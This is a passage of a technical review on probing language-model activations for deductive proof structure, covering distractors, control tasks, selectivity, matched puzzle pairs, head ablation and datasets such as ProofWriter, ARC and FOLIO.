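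Without distractors, longer proofs were no harder for either model. McGinness and Baumgartner suggest this is because a model can get the answer by counting how often "not" appears. With distractors, GPT-4's accuracy fell with every extra hop, as expected if it had to work through the proof. But the distractors also raised the average prompt length from 42 tokens to 111, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of losing the "not" count as a cue.

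*QMFOL* (2026) adds up to 20 distractor rules to logic puzzles, and accuracy generally declines as their number grows. To control for length, the paper also tests the puzzles without distractors but with 600 tokens of filler, which had only a minimal effect on Qwen3-32B, the least robust model tested. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distractors more similar to the question lowered accuracy and made models reason for longer, while the length of the distractors didn't affect the length of the reasoning. So a probe study that replaces unconnected statements with near misses may change how the model behaves, even if the theory stays the same length.

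### When several chains compete

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied distractors in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, which Pan and colleagues mention in their survey. They gave models problems such as "A is the father of B, and B is the father of C", and asked for A's grandchild. Three pretrained models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, could solve this. When the prompt also said that D is the father of E and E is the father of F, the models guessed between C and F.

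To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each prompt contained five separate chains of the form A→B, B→C, in random order and sometimes interleaved, and ended with the start of one chain. The model had to output the end of that chain. For about the first 400 training steps, it learned only to pick one of the five ends at random. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

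During the guessing stage, the model works as follows:

1. In the first layer, each entity to the right of an arrow copies the entity to its left. B copies A, and C copies B.
2. In the second layer, each entity on the right collects all the left-hand entities that came before it.
3. In the third layer, the query attends equally to all the entities on the right, which are the Bs and Cs of the five chains. What they collected counts against the entities collected. B also appears on the left of an arrow, so its positive and negative contributions cancel. Only the Cs remain.

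This procedure does not take into account which chain the query belongs to, but after the abrupt improvement, the model follows the query's own chain. In the second layer, the query attends to the B that has copied A, and in the third layer, it uses that B to find the right C. Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism, and it needs one layer per hop plus the initial copying layer.

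With a single chain, a model that links the premises and one that just picks an endpoint would both be right every time, because there is only one endpoint. A selection probe couldn't distinguish them either, since every statement belongs to the proof. With five parallel chains, guessing an endpoint is right only about 20% of the time, so parallel chains are especially useful for testing whether a model has linked the premises.

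The small transformer also helps interpret LLaMA's falling selection score. Its accuracy was no better than chance when its attention from the query was spread evenly over all the chains. The LLaMA trained on ProofWriter made no mistakes with 24 statements, so its attention was probably more selective than the average over its heads suggests. The comparison is loose because LLaMA has many more layers and heads.

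### Reporting distractors by number, kind and position

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) isolates the number of distractors well by keeping the proof at four steps and adding between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules. But the rules are meant to use entities that don't occur in the proof, so even 128 of them test only whether a model can ignore unconnected statements. A probing study that varied only this number could report a high accuracy that might not hold for near misses or parallel chains.

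A distractor's position can also change the score, because a distractor can affect the hidden states over a statement only if it comes before that statement. Two studies that give the same model the same statements in different orders could therefore get different scores.

A paper should report how many statements the proof uses, how many distractors of each kind there are and where they appear. It should also give the model's own accuracy, the share of used statements that the probe finds and, for each kind of distractor, the share that the probe wrongly marks as used. In the earlier example, these figures would show that the probe with 90% accuracy made no errors on the 15 unconnected statements but wrongly marked both of the other distractors as used.

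A distractor is a dead end if it helps to derive another conclusion about Erin but not the query. Dead ends need a separate score, because a method that marks one as used may be correctly reading a model that explores more than the gold proof. ProofWriter doesn't label its distractors by kind, but it supplies the logical form of each theory, so a program can sort them.

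## Which controls separate reading the model from reading the text?

Matched distractors and shuffled sentences can remove many cues from a puzzle, but the text still determines the gold proof. ProofWriter's generator finds the proof by applying the rules to the facts, and a program given the theory and the query can do the same. If a model's activations preserve the text, a powerful enough probe could parse the puzzle, deduce the proof itself and get a perfect recovery score, even if the model had done no deduction.

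Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe the general problem. If a representation loses nothing of its input, an expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove a version of this using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much learning B reduces our uncertainty about A. Processing a text can't add information about its proof. If different texts always produce different activations, it doesn't lose any either, so

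I(proof; activations) = I(proof; text).

Pimentel and colleagues, who studied grammar, conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. By the same argument, we would learn only about the dataset from a perfect probe on ProofWriter.

The equation leaves out the effort of extracting the information. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but the original is far more useful. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues use this example in *Conditional probing* (2021) to argue that probing should measure what a limited kind of probe can extract. Suppose a linear probe reads only the hidden states over "Erin is cold" and correctly marks the fact as used. The probe has no access to the rule about cold people, so the network must have brought that information into those hidden states.

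A large probe may do the deduction itself, which is a good reason to use small probes, although Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, whatever its size. On a deduction dataset, their advice would eventually lead to a probe that contains a theorem prover. But even a small probe can read a cue that merely correlates with the proof. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes beat chance on a concept missing from the representation, as long as the representation contained a correlated feature. A researcher therefore has to check both whether the probe is doing the deduction and whether it is reading a cue.

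### Random weights and shuffled labels

One control tests the probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe scores as well there as on the trained model, its score is no evidence that training contributed. This control exposes cues that survive random processing, such as position and length, but not cues that only a trained network passes on, such as a match between two words.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can also make the trained model look worse than it is. Hewitt and Liang used a linear probe to predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from ELMo, an early language model. The probe was right 96.6% of the time on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% of the time on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang explain that the untrained network made individual words easier to recognise, and most words usually have the same part of speech. The small gap therefore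 need not mean that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about grammar. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, many early probing methods even seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

Shuffling the labels can't separate reading the model from reading the text, because any probe would score at chance on new puzzles with random labels. A powerful probe can memorise the random labels of its training puzzles, but this doesn't help it predict new ones, and neither would a built-in theorem prover. Zhong and colleagues take their probes' failure on shuffled labels as confirmation that the original success didn't come from the probes' expressivity alone, but any probe would have failed this test. Shuffled labels are still worth running because they measure chance performance and can reveal mistakes, such as test puzzles that leaked into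 the training set.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use random labels that a probe can learn. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a verb. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

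selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Their linear probe scored 97.2 on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real labels but much better at memorising the random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

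Selectivity also differed between the two networks that had looked equally good. It was 31.4 for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity when applied to ELMo.

(Hou and colleagues call their comparison with a randomly initialised LLaMA a control task and cite Hewitt and Liang, but it changes the network and keeps the labels, so it doesn't measure selectivity.)

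To make a control task for the Erin puzzle, we could toss a coin for each property and label every statement by the last property it mentions:

| Statement | Last property | Control label | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Erin is cold | cold | 1 | 1 |
| S2: If someone is cold then they are rough | rough | 0 | 1 |
| S3: If someone is rough then they are white | white | 1 | 1 |
| S4: Bob is kind | kind | 0 | 0 |
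| S5: If someone is kind then they are green | green | 1 | 0 |

Each coin toss applies to the whole dataset, so a statement that ends in "cold" has the control label 1 in every puzzle, while its gold label varies with the proof. Suppose a linear probe scores 85% on the gold labels and 60% on the control labels, while a larger probe scores 88% and 86%. Selectivity, the gold score minus the control score, is 25 points for the linear probe and 2 for the larger one. The larger probe's extra three points on the gold labels are poor evidence about the model, since that probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones.

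Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe memorised the real task. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a lookup table would be the ideal solution to a control task, and that there is nothing inherently wrong with a probe that can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that a high control score may come from a representation that makes words easy to identify, rather than from the probe. Its own probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech and seemed unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite.

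For deduction, the bigger worry is that a probe can get high selectivity by detecting only word overlap. A probe that marks every statement sharing a word with the query might score 80% on the gold labels and 50% on the control labels, which gives a selectivity of 30 percentage points. The control labels don't depend on the query, so comparing against them can't rule out this shortcut. Belinkov notes more generally that it is unclear how to apply control tasks beyond properties of single words.

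*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that could be adapted to deduction datasets. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Patching works more often for early positions, so the control shuffles the real labels only among hidden states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only that early positions succeed more often. All 50 of the main probes outperformed this control.

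For proofs, we could group statements by their position, whether they are facts or rules, and which words they share with the query, then shuffle the gold labels within each group. A method's score on the shuffled labels comes from those cues. If it scores higher on the real labels, it must be using other information as well.

### Baselines that use only the text

Text baselines measure how much of a recovery score is possible without the model's hidden states over the full puzzle. A single-statement baseline, like the node-only baseline of Zhong and colleagues, runs the model on a statement such as "Erin is cold" without the theory. It can show what can be predicted from the statement's own wording, but it can't detect a match with any other statement. A linear bag-of-words classifier can't represent that two particular statements share a word, even if it receives the words of the whole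 puzzle, because it adds up the evidence word by word.

Stronger text baselines are easy to add. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a request demands of a model, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were fully correct on 60.45% of these, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for three text classifiers, one of which used sentence embeddings. By contrast, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the prediction of whether an answer would be correct by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

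A study of proofs needs a pairwise overlap baseline in particular. The baseline's inputs should include whether each statement shares a name or property with the query, and how many other statements it shares words with. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses comparable features for steps in a model's written reasoning, including each step's length, position and similarity to the prompt.

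For deduction, the strongest classifier that can be built from the text is a theorem prover, which scores 100%, so no probe could beat it. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a comparison with something like the strongest text classifier for detecting whether a model saw a benchmark in training, but there the classifier uses surface differences between two sets of items. A researcher studying deduction has to decide which cues count as surface features and which operations count as deduction. One reasonable choice is to count sharing a word with the query as a surface feature, and following a chain of rules in the right direction as deduction.

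Another baseline is a probe of the same size trained on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. These depend only on the token, so they carry no information about the theory unless the researcher also supplies the embeddings of the other statements. In a similar test, Pimentel and colleagues found that multilingual BERT, which was trained on many languages, provided more information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors did in only five of eleven languages. But the model may beat this baseline only by matching repeated words, which a linear probe can't do on its own.

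### Adding the baseline to the probe's input

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide what the model contributes. Suppose overlap determines whether 60 out of 100 statements belong to the proof, and a baseline guesses on the other 40. If the labels are balanced, it gets 60 + 20 = 80 right on average. Suppose also that the hidden states reveal the answer for those other 40 statements and nothing about the first 60. A probe on the hidden states has to guess on the first 60, so it gets 40 + 30 = 70 right on average. The difference is −10, although the hidden states contain everything that overlap misses.

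Conditional probing solves this by giving the probe both sources. If B is the baseline's features, H the hidden states and **0** a vector of zeros in place of the hidden states, then

conditional score = Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; **0**]),

where Perf is the score of a probe trained on that input. In the example, a probe that combines both sources well gets all 100 right, so the conditional score is 100 − 80 = 20.

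Hewitt and colleagues used this method on RoBERTa, where ordinary probing had suggested that part-of-speech information decayed in the later layers. Most of the decay disappeared when they conditioned on the input embeddings, so the model had mainly lost information that was already in the input. Zhong and colleagues also found a mild decline in the late layers when they probed for proof structure. Conditioning on overlap and position might show whether those layers lose the proof structure or only the cues that go with it. The method can only account for cues that the researcher includes in B, and only as far as the probe can use them.

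The table shows which problems each control can expose. "Grammar" means telling facts from rules, and "overlap" means sharing words with the query.

| Control | Memorised words | Position | Grammar | Overlap | Probe does the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Shuffled labels | No | No | No | No | No |
| Word-level control task | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
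| Labels shuffled within groups | No | If grouped by it | If grouped by it | If grouped by it | No |
| Single statement | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bag of words | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pairwise overlap | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Same probe on input embeddings | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Conditional probing | If in B | If in B | If in B | If in B | No |

No control in the table can show that the model used the information the probe found. To show that, the researcher has to relate the probe's output to the model's answers.

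### Same words, different proof

A matched pair consists of two puzzles that contain the same words but have different proofs. Here is one based on the Erin puzzle:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | If someone is cold then they are rough | If someone is cold then they are green |
| Second rule | If someone is blue then they are green | If someone is blue then they are rough |
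| Third rule | If someone is rough then they are white | If someone is rough then they are white |
| Facts | Erin is cold. Erin is blue. | Erin is cold. Erin is blue. |
| Query | Erin is white (true) | Erin is white (true) |
| Fact in the proof | Erin is cold | Erin is blue |

"Erin is cold" belongs to the proof in version A but not in version B. Its wording, position and overlap with the query are the same in both, and so is the answer to the query. A probe that relies only on these cues will label the fact the same way in both versions, so it will be wrong in one. The probe can get both right only if it or the model follows the chain from "cold" to "white".

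The rules have to come before the facts. Otherwise, a model that reads from left to right would have identical hidden states over "Erin is cold" in both versions, even if it reasoned perfectly.

Zhong and colleagues say they favour controls that break the graph structure and preserve the surface form. Their shuffled labels break the structure only in the annotation, and the text keeps its original proof. In a matched pair, the proof itself changes, so the model's computation should change too.

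### New wording and wrong answers

Testing a probe on templates that it wasn't trained on shows whether it learned the wording. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance after information about the source of each question, the number of answer options and the length of the response was removed. A proof probe could be trained on rules of the form "If someone is cold then they are rough" and tested on "Cold people are rough", with new names and properties. If its score falls, the researcher should check whether the model still solves the reworded puzzles. The researcher should also check whether a probe trained on the new wording succeeds, because the model may represent the same proof differently.

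The model's mistakes are even more informative. When a model answers wrongly because it followed the wrong rule, a faithful reading should show that rule and therefore disagree with the gold proof. A probe that works out the proof from the text would agree with the gold proof whether the model was right or wrong.

Zhong and colleagues measured how well a probe recovered the gold proof's steps as Qwen3-14B wrote its reasoning. Recovery started at a similar level for right and wrong answers, then rose when the final answer was right and stayed roughly flat when it was wrong. This is encouraging, but they scored both groups against the gold proof, so we don't know whether, for wrong answers, the probe found the steps the model actually took. The difference may also come partly from steps the model had already written down.

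Changing the puzzle can show which facts a model relied on, which a true-or-false answer alone can't. In version A, replacing "Erin is cold" with "Erin is tall" makes the query false, while replacing "Erin is blue" leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a model's answer changes only when "Erin is blue" is replaced, the answer depends on the wrong fact, and a faithful probe should mark that fact as used.

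### What an intervention adds

Changing the activations directly can test whether the model uses the information a probe found, which a recovery score can't show. Belinkov describes a study by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded properties that were useless for their task, and another by Elazar and colleagues in which removing properties that probes could easily read did not always hurt performance much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then test. Zhong and colleagues did this by shifting a small Qwen3 model's hidden states towards the gold proof. On puzzles the model had originally got wrong, 47 of 363 new attempts were right without a shift, 63 with one shift and 73 with three. On puzzles it had originally got right, the totals barely changed. The improvement suggests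 that the shifted states affect the answer, but Zhong and colleagues compared the shifts only with no shift. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* also compared the direction it had identified with 20 random ones and found no significant advantage. Without a comparison with random directions, we can't tell whether an effect comes from the proof information or from disturbing the model in a helpful place.

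### A protocol for one experiment

Suppose a researcher claims that, while a model solves the Erin puzzle, its hidden states mark the fact its answer depends on. The following experiment would test this claim, and works best with a model that solves most of the puzzles but makes some mistakes.

1. **Build the puzzles.** Generate 2,000 matched pairs like A and B, using each property equally often. State the query first, then the rules, then the two facts, and repeat the query at the end. Vary the order of the rules and facts between pairs but not within a pair. Use a solver to confirm that only one of the facts supports the query. Merging rules doesn't change which fact the proof needs, so the experiment can score facts safely. Scoring individual steps would require certified puzzles like those of Juran and colleagues.
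2. **Find out what the answers depend on.** Give the model each puzzle, then repeat it with each fact in turn replaced by "Erin is tall". Record which replacement changes the answer. Set aside the puzzles where neither or both do.
3. **Train the probe.** Use half of the pairs, and only those in which the model's answers depend on the right fact. Average the hidden states over each fact and train a linear probe to mark the fact as used or unused. Choose the layer with the training pairs alone, as *Why2Speak* (2026) does in a study of models that decide whether to act, because picking the layer with the best test score would inflate the result.
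4. **Test it on new wording.** In the other half, use new properties and rules of the form "Cold people are rough". Give credit for a pair only if the probe marks "Erin is cold" (or the corresponding fact) as used in A and unused in B. Random guessing scores 25%. A probe that relies on the fact's wording, position or overlap gives the same output twice and scores 0%.
5. **Run the controls.** Train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights and on the input embeddings of the facts. The embeddings are identical in A and B, so any score above 0% there reveals a mistake in the setup.
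6. **Examine the model's mistakes.** Apply the probe to the puzzles where the answer depended on the wrong fact.
7. **Intervene.** Shift the hidden states over the relevant fact towards "unused", and compare the effect on the answers with random shifts of the same size.

The researcher should decide in advance how to interpret the results:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The pair score is no higher than on the random copy | No evidence of recovery from the trained model |
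| The score is high on the old wording but about 25% or lower on the new, and the model still solves the new puzzles | The probe learned features of the old wording |
| The probe marks the gold fact even when the answer depends on the other one | Evidence against the claim |
| The probe marks whichever fact the answer depends on | Evidence for the claim |
| The shift changes answers no more often than random shifts | The information may be present, but there is no evidence that the model uses it |

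The model's mistakes provide the most direct test. Suppose there are 100 puzzles like version A, where the model's answer depends on "Erin is blue" but the gold proof uses "Erin is cold". If the probe marks "Erin is cold" in 90 of them, the claim fails, even if the pair score was high. The probe may have computed the proof itself, or the model may have computed it and then not used it, but in both cases the probe didn't find what the answer depended on. If the probe marks "Erin is blue" in 90 of them, it can't simply be computing the gold proof from the text, because then it would have marked "Erin is cold".

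## Do findings carry over to other datasets and to natural text?

A probe could pass every test in that protocol and still work only on puzzles from one generator. Few studies have checked for this. The closest is *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (2026), in which Nguyen, Dang and Inoue identified the attention heads that matter on one set of puzzles and then removed the same heads when testing on two other sets.

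### Heads located on letters and removed on other benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues reduced deduction to single letters. In their notation, the core of the Erin puzzle would be:

```
# (Rule1): If C then R
# (Rule2): If R then W
# (Rule3): C is true
# (Question): truth value of W?
```

The prompt also contains solved examples, and the model writes its own solution in the same style:

```
KB = {C}
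=> F(KB['C'], Rule1) => 'R'
KB = {C, R}
=> F(KB['R'], Rule2) => 'W'
```

Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's phi-4 on puzzles with 8 to 18 facts and rules. In these puzzles, KB lists everything known so far, and each step involves three decisions: which known letter to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. All four models were least certain at these decisions.

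Some of this uncertainty arises because several next steps can be valid. The solved examples always follow the same search order, so there is one right next step even when the query has several proofs. A model therefore has to infer that order from the examples as well as apply the rules.

To find the heads behind each decision, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that matters, such as one fact or the condition of one rule. The altered prompt makes a different letter or rule the right choice. They ran the model on the altered prompt, replaced the output of a single head with its output from the original prompt, and measured how far this restored the original choice:

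effect of a head = average of [P(original choice, with the head replaced) − P(original choice, without)].

One head in Llama raised the probability of the original rule by more than 30 percentage points. The largest effects in the Qwen models were above 12 points. Heads that carry facts and rules forward from the prompt tend to be in earlier layers than heads that affect the decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues then set to zero the outputs of the five heads with the largest effects for each of six roles, such as reading a rule or selecting one (eight per role for phi-4). These made up about 3% of a model's heads. On the letter puzzles, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in all four models, from about 65% for Qwen3-8B and about 50% for Llama.

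The same heads also mattered on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter. Without them, phi-4 scored 44.6% on PrOntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. Both scores are slightly below chance. The models still wrote in the right format, but the steps were wrong. Removing a random 3% of heads did much less damage, averaged over three draws.

### How general are these heads?

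Nguyen and colleagues show that the heads matter beyond the puzzles used to find them. But the researchers posed PrOntoQA and ProofWriter in the same symbolic style, with solved examples and the same kind of written steps. Heads that fill in the slots of this notation would transfer to any problem written in it. The researchers' claim that heads have the same roles across datasets with the same task and format therefore fits the evidence better than their broader conclusion that the heads generalise well and are not specific to one domain or dataset.

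The next test would be to remove the heads while the models answer the original English puzzles without symbolic notation. If accuracy still fell to chance, the notation could not explain the drop.

Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also raise doubt about whether the heads are specific to deduction. Removing the heads for one decision at a time reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing all of them together reduced it substantially more than removing the same share of heads at random, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where the loss on MMLU is called slight. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models also use their deduction heads to retrieve and apply general knowledge. It seems at least as likely that some of these heads perform a more basic operation that both deduction and exam questions depend on, such as finding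 an earlier item in the prompt and copying it.

Removing random heads is also a weak comparison, because a typical head may contribute little to any particular task. A stronger comparison would be to remove heads that matter as much for a task without deduction, such as looking up a name in a list. If that also reduced phi-4 to guessing on ProofWriter, we would have little reason to call the original set deduction heads.

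The model in this experiment writes out its reasoning, so later steps can draw on the text of earlier ones. The experiment identifies heads that help write the next step of a proof, but even a perfect result would not show whether a model that answers immediately goes through the same steps internally.

### What a model trained from scratch can settle

Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, call these two cases horizontal and vertical reasoning. In horizontal reasoning, the model writes down intermediate steps and uses them. In vertical reasoning, it has to work through the steps across its layers before producing the first token. Maltoni and Ferrara trained very small transformers on both, so they knew every example the models had seen.

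The first task gives five rules between letters, such as A→B and B→C, and asks whether another rule follows from them. The model writes out the chain and then outputs 1 or 0. A two-layer network with one attention head per layer and about 144,000 parameters learned this from 3,072 examples. It answered almost all of the 1,024 test examples correctly, and none of them were in the training data. The generator can produce hundreds of billions of different puzzles, so memorising the training set would not have helped.

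The network is small enough for Maltoni and Ferrara to explain nearly every step. With the Erin puzzle in letters, it would work like this:

1. The first layer copies letters forward, so the position of R in "C→R" also holds information about C.
2. When the model has written "C→", the second layer finds the rule that starts with C and retrieves its ending, R.
3. When the model has finished writing "C→R", the second layer finds a rule that starts with R and begins the next step with it.
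4. At the end, the model checks whether the conclusion in the query, W, is the ending of any rule it has written.

An induction head, the kind of head that continues a repeated passage, performs the second step, and the third step works similarly. On 4,096 new puzzles, over 99% of the attention at these two steps went to the expected letter. This network performs deduction through the same word matching that makes attention scores so hard to interpret on ProofWriter.

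Control over the training data also exposed a shortcut. In an early version of the generator, every true example used all five rules in one chain, and every false example contained one extra letter. A small network trained only to output 1 or 0 did well on these puzzles by counting the different letters, though it appeared to be reasoning. Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in it, and further tests revealed the counting. After they fixed the generator, even a larger network trained on 150,000 examples only memorised them and performed close to chance on new ones. Such a shortcut would be much harder to trace in a pretrained model, because nobody can regenerate its training data without the suspected cue.

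In their second task, the model is given the links of a tree in random order and has to write the path between the root and a particular leaf. Starting from the leaf is easy because each point has only one parent, and a two-layer network reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the training data. Starting from the root requires knowing which branch leads to the leaf before writing anything. The same network reached only 54% after fifty passes, though a six-layer network reached 99.9%. The path is the same in both directions, but the model is forced to find it internally only when it starts from the root. A researcher should therefore expect to find more of a proof in a model's activations when the required output doesn't let the model write the steps in a convenient order.

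*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) looks for such internal steps in models with different numbers of layers. It aligns the hidden states from middle layers with those at the output, then reads from them whether each intermediate statement is provable, without training a probe on that question. A logic solver provides the correct answers. On puzzles up to depth 6, the readings matched the solver better in models with more layers. The method also avoids a problem with gold proofs, because whether a statement is provable doesn't depend on which proof the model uses. But a model that derives everything it can would score well without singling out the steps the query needs.

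These findings don't show how a pretrained model reasons. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that larger models may not solve a logic problem the same way a small transformer does. Their tools also benefit from features of the dataset that ordinary text lacks. For example, rules always start at fixed positions, so the network can use position to tell a rule's condition from its conclusion. Even in this setting, training doesn't always find the procedure, since only about 20% of runs with the smallest network succeeded within 250 passes.

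Maltoni and Ferrara note that studies of pretrained models, by contrast, usually involve only a few rules and often can't exclude a sophisticated statistical shortcut. We know that the heads found by Nguyen and colleagues affect which rule the model chooses, but not yet how. If someone showed that these heads match a rule's condition to a known fact, as the small network does, the two kinds of study would support each other.

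### Why do science questions score higher than ProofWriter?

Hou and colleagues made the one direct comparison between templated and more natural text. They also applied their attention probe to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams, using about 1,000 questions whose reasoning trees other researchers had annotated. The scores below are for LLaMA with four examples in the prompt, rescaled so that a copy of the model with random weights would score 0.

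| Questions | Model's accuracy | Selection | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, one step, 4 statements | 95.1% | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| ProofWriter, one step, 24 statements | 86.1% | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| ARC, one step | 56.3% | 97.5 | 61.7 |
| ARC, two steps | 55.4% | 96.5 | 53.4 |

The selection score is almost perfect on ARC, where the model gets over 40% of the questions wrong, and poor on ProofWriter, where it gets most questions right. If selection measured how well a model reasons, we would expect the score to be higher on ProofWriter.

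If the probe had been perfect on the ARC questions that LLaMA answered correctly and at chance on the others, its score before rescaling would have been about 78. It was 98.8, so LLaMA's attention must distinguish the useful statements even when its answer is wrong. LLaMA might identify the right statements but fail to combine them, or it might have trouble with the multiple-choice format. Or the attention might follow something that has little to do with answering the question.

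Position and sentence length are unlikely explanations, because they would also affect a network with random weights, and the probe scores only 51 on the random copy. Whatever separates the statements must depend on what LLaMA learned in training. Here are three possibilities:

- **The distractors may be easy.** Hou and colleagues don't explain where the unused statements in ARC come from. If they are about other topics, a model could exclude them by subject. In ProofWriter, nearly every statement is about the same few names and properties, so the topic gives nothing away.
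- **The text is familiar.** A model trained on ordinary text has seen that friction goes with heat and that metals conduct electricity. Its attention may link such statements by association, without any deduction. Nothing in that text links being cold to being rough.
- **The theories may be shorter.** Hou and colleagues don't report the number of statements per ARC question. On ProofWriter, the score falls steeply as distractors are added, so a few distractors per question would help. This can't be the whole explanation, since the score on ProofWriter is only 44.8 with four statements.

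The layer results fit the first two explanations. On ARC, as on ProofWriter, the selection score stops improving at layer 2, which is early for deduction but not for matching words or topics. A good test would be to replace the unused statements with true ones on the same topic. If the score fell to ProofWriter's level, the original unused statements would explain the gap.

The height score falls instead, from between 78 and 93 on one-step ProofWriter puzzles with distractors to 62 on ARC. One would expect this drop if grammar had inflated the ProofWriter score, since science statements don't divide as neatly into facts and rules. But 62 is still far above the random copy's score, so some information about the order of the statements remains without the templates. That information could reflect reasoning or a weaker cue similar to grammar, for example if general principles tend to come higher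 in the annotated trees than specific observations.

### ParaRules, the easiest next step

ARC differs from ProofWriter in wording, logic, subject and annotation, so comparing results on the two can't isolate the effect of natural language. ParaRules could come much closer to isolating it, because it keeps RuleTaker's logic and gold proofs but rewords the sentences. It is also large enough to train and test probes. However, no published study seems to have recovered its proofs from a model's activations. Tafjord and colleagues report that their step-by-step system handles more varied language than it saw in training, but that result concerns the proofs it writes, not its hidden states.

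A researcher could train a probe on ProofWriter's templates, freeze it and apply it to ParaRules. But ParaRules often combines all the facts about one person into a single sentence, so the probe could find the fact used in a proof about Alan just by matching his name. The researcher should therefore score the probe only on whether it picks the right rules, which apply to anyone and so don't mention Alan.

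### What stands in the way on FOLIO?

FOLIO would be a more demanding test, since people wrote both its problems and its sentences. No study appears to recover proofs from activations on FOLIO or on P-FOLIO, which adds human-written proofs, although one may exist. Research on FOLIO has mostly examined the answers and proofs that models write. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), for example, a language model proposes a proof and a theorem prover checks each step. Canoğlu and Qara explicitly don't assume that a step that passes faithfully explains the model's internal reasoning.

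Current models are good enough at FOLIO to make probing worthwhile. Canoğlu and Qara tested five of them, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Average accuracy was 80.0% when the models gave only an answer and 80.9% when they first wrote out their reasoning. On ProofWriter, the averages were 83.2% and 87.0%. Written reasoning added very little accuracy on FOLIO, so the models must either do much of the reasoning internally or get many answers without a proof. Probing might help show which, but it faces four obstacles.

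The first limitation is the small number of problems, 182 in Canoğlu and Qara's test set. With six or seven premises each, they provide only about 1,200 statements for training a linear probe, whose input might be hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Such a probe could fit its training labels perfectly without learning anything general. Training on ProofWriter and using FOLIO only for testing would avoid this. The result would still be imprecise, since an accuracy of 80% on 182 problems has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and the true margin is larger because many of the problems share premises.

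FOLIO's premises also use richer logic, including "either … or", "if and only if" and "some". A probe trained on if-then rules has no category for these. It isn't obvious what height an "either … or" premise should have, or whether using it counts as one step or two. Juran and colleagues therefore analysed only FOLIO's premises, not its proof steps. Selecting premises is also the more realistic task for a probe.

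Background knowledge is harder to deal with. Many of FOLIO's topics come from Wikipedia, which language models have almost certainly seen in training, so a model may answer from memory, as it can with PrOntoQA's true ontologies. Researchers could first ask each question without the premises and set aside those the model gets right, but this would also remove some questions it guessed correctly by luck, and the dataset is already small. Replacing real names with invented ones would keep more of the problems but make the text less natural.

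Finally, FOLIO's annotations are disputed. *LINC* (2023), which tests a system that translates problems into logic for a theorem prover, excluded 22 of FOLIO's 204 validation examples. In 10, the number of formulas didn't match the number of premises. Another 4 had unbalanced brackets, and in 8 the formulas led to a different label from the published one. Brunello and colleagues later found far more faulty formulas, partly because a prover exposes only mistakes that stop it or change the answer. A formula can misstate its sentence and still produce the right label, in which case the list of premises needed for the proof may be wrong.

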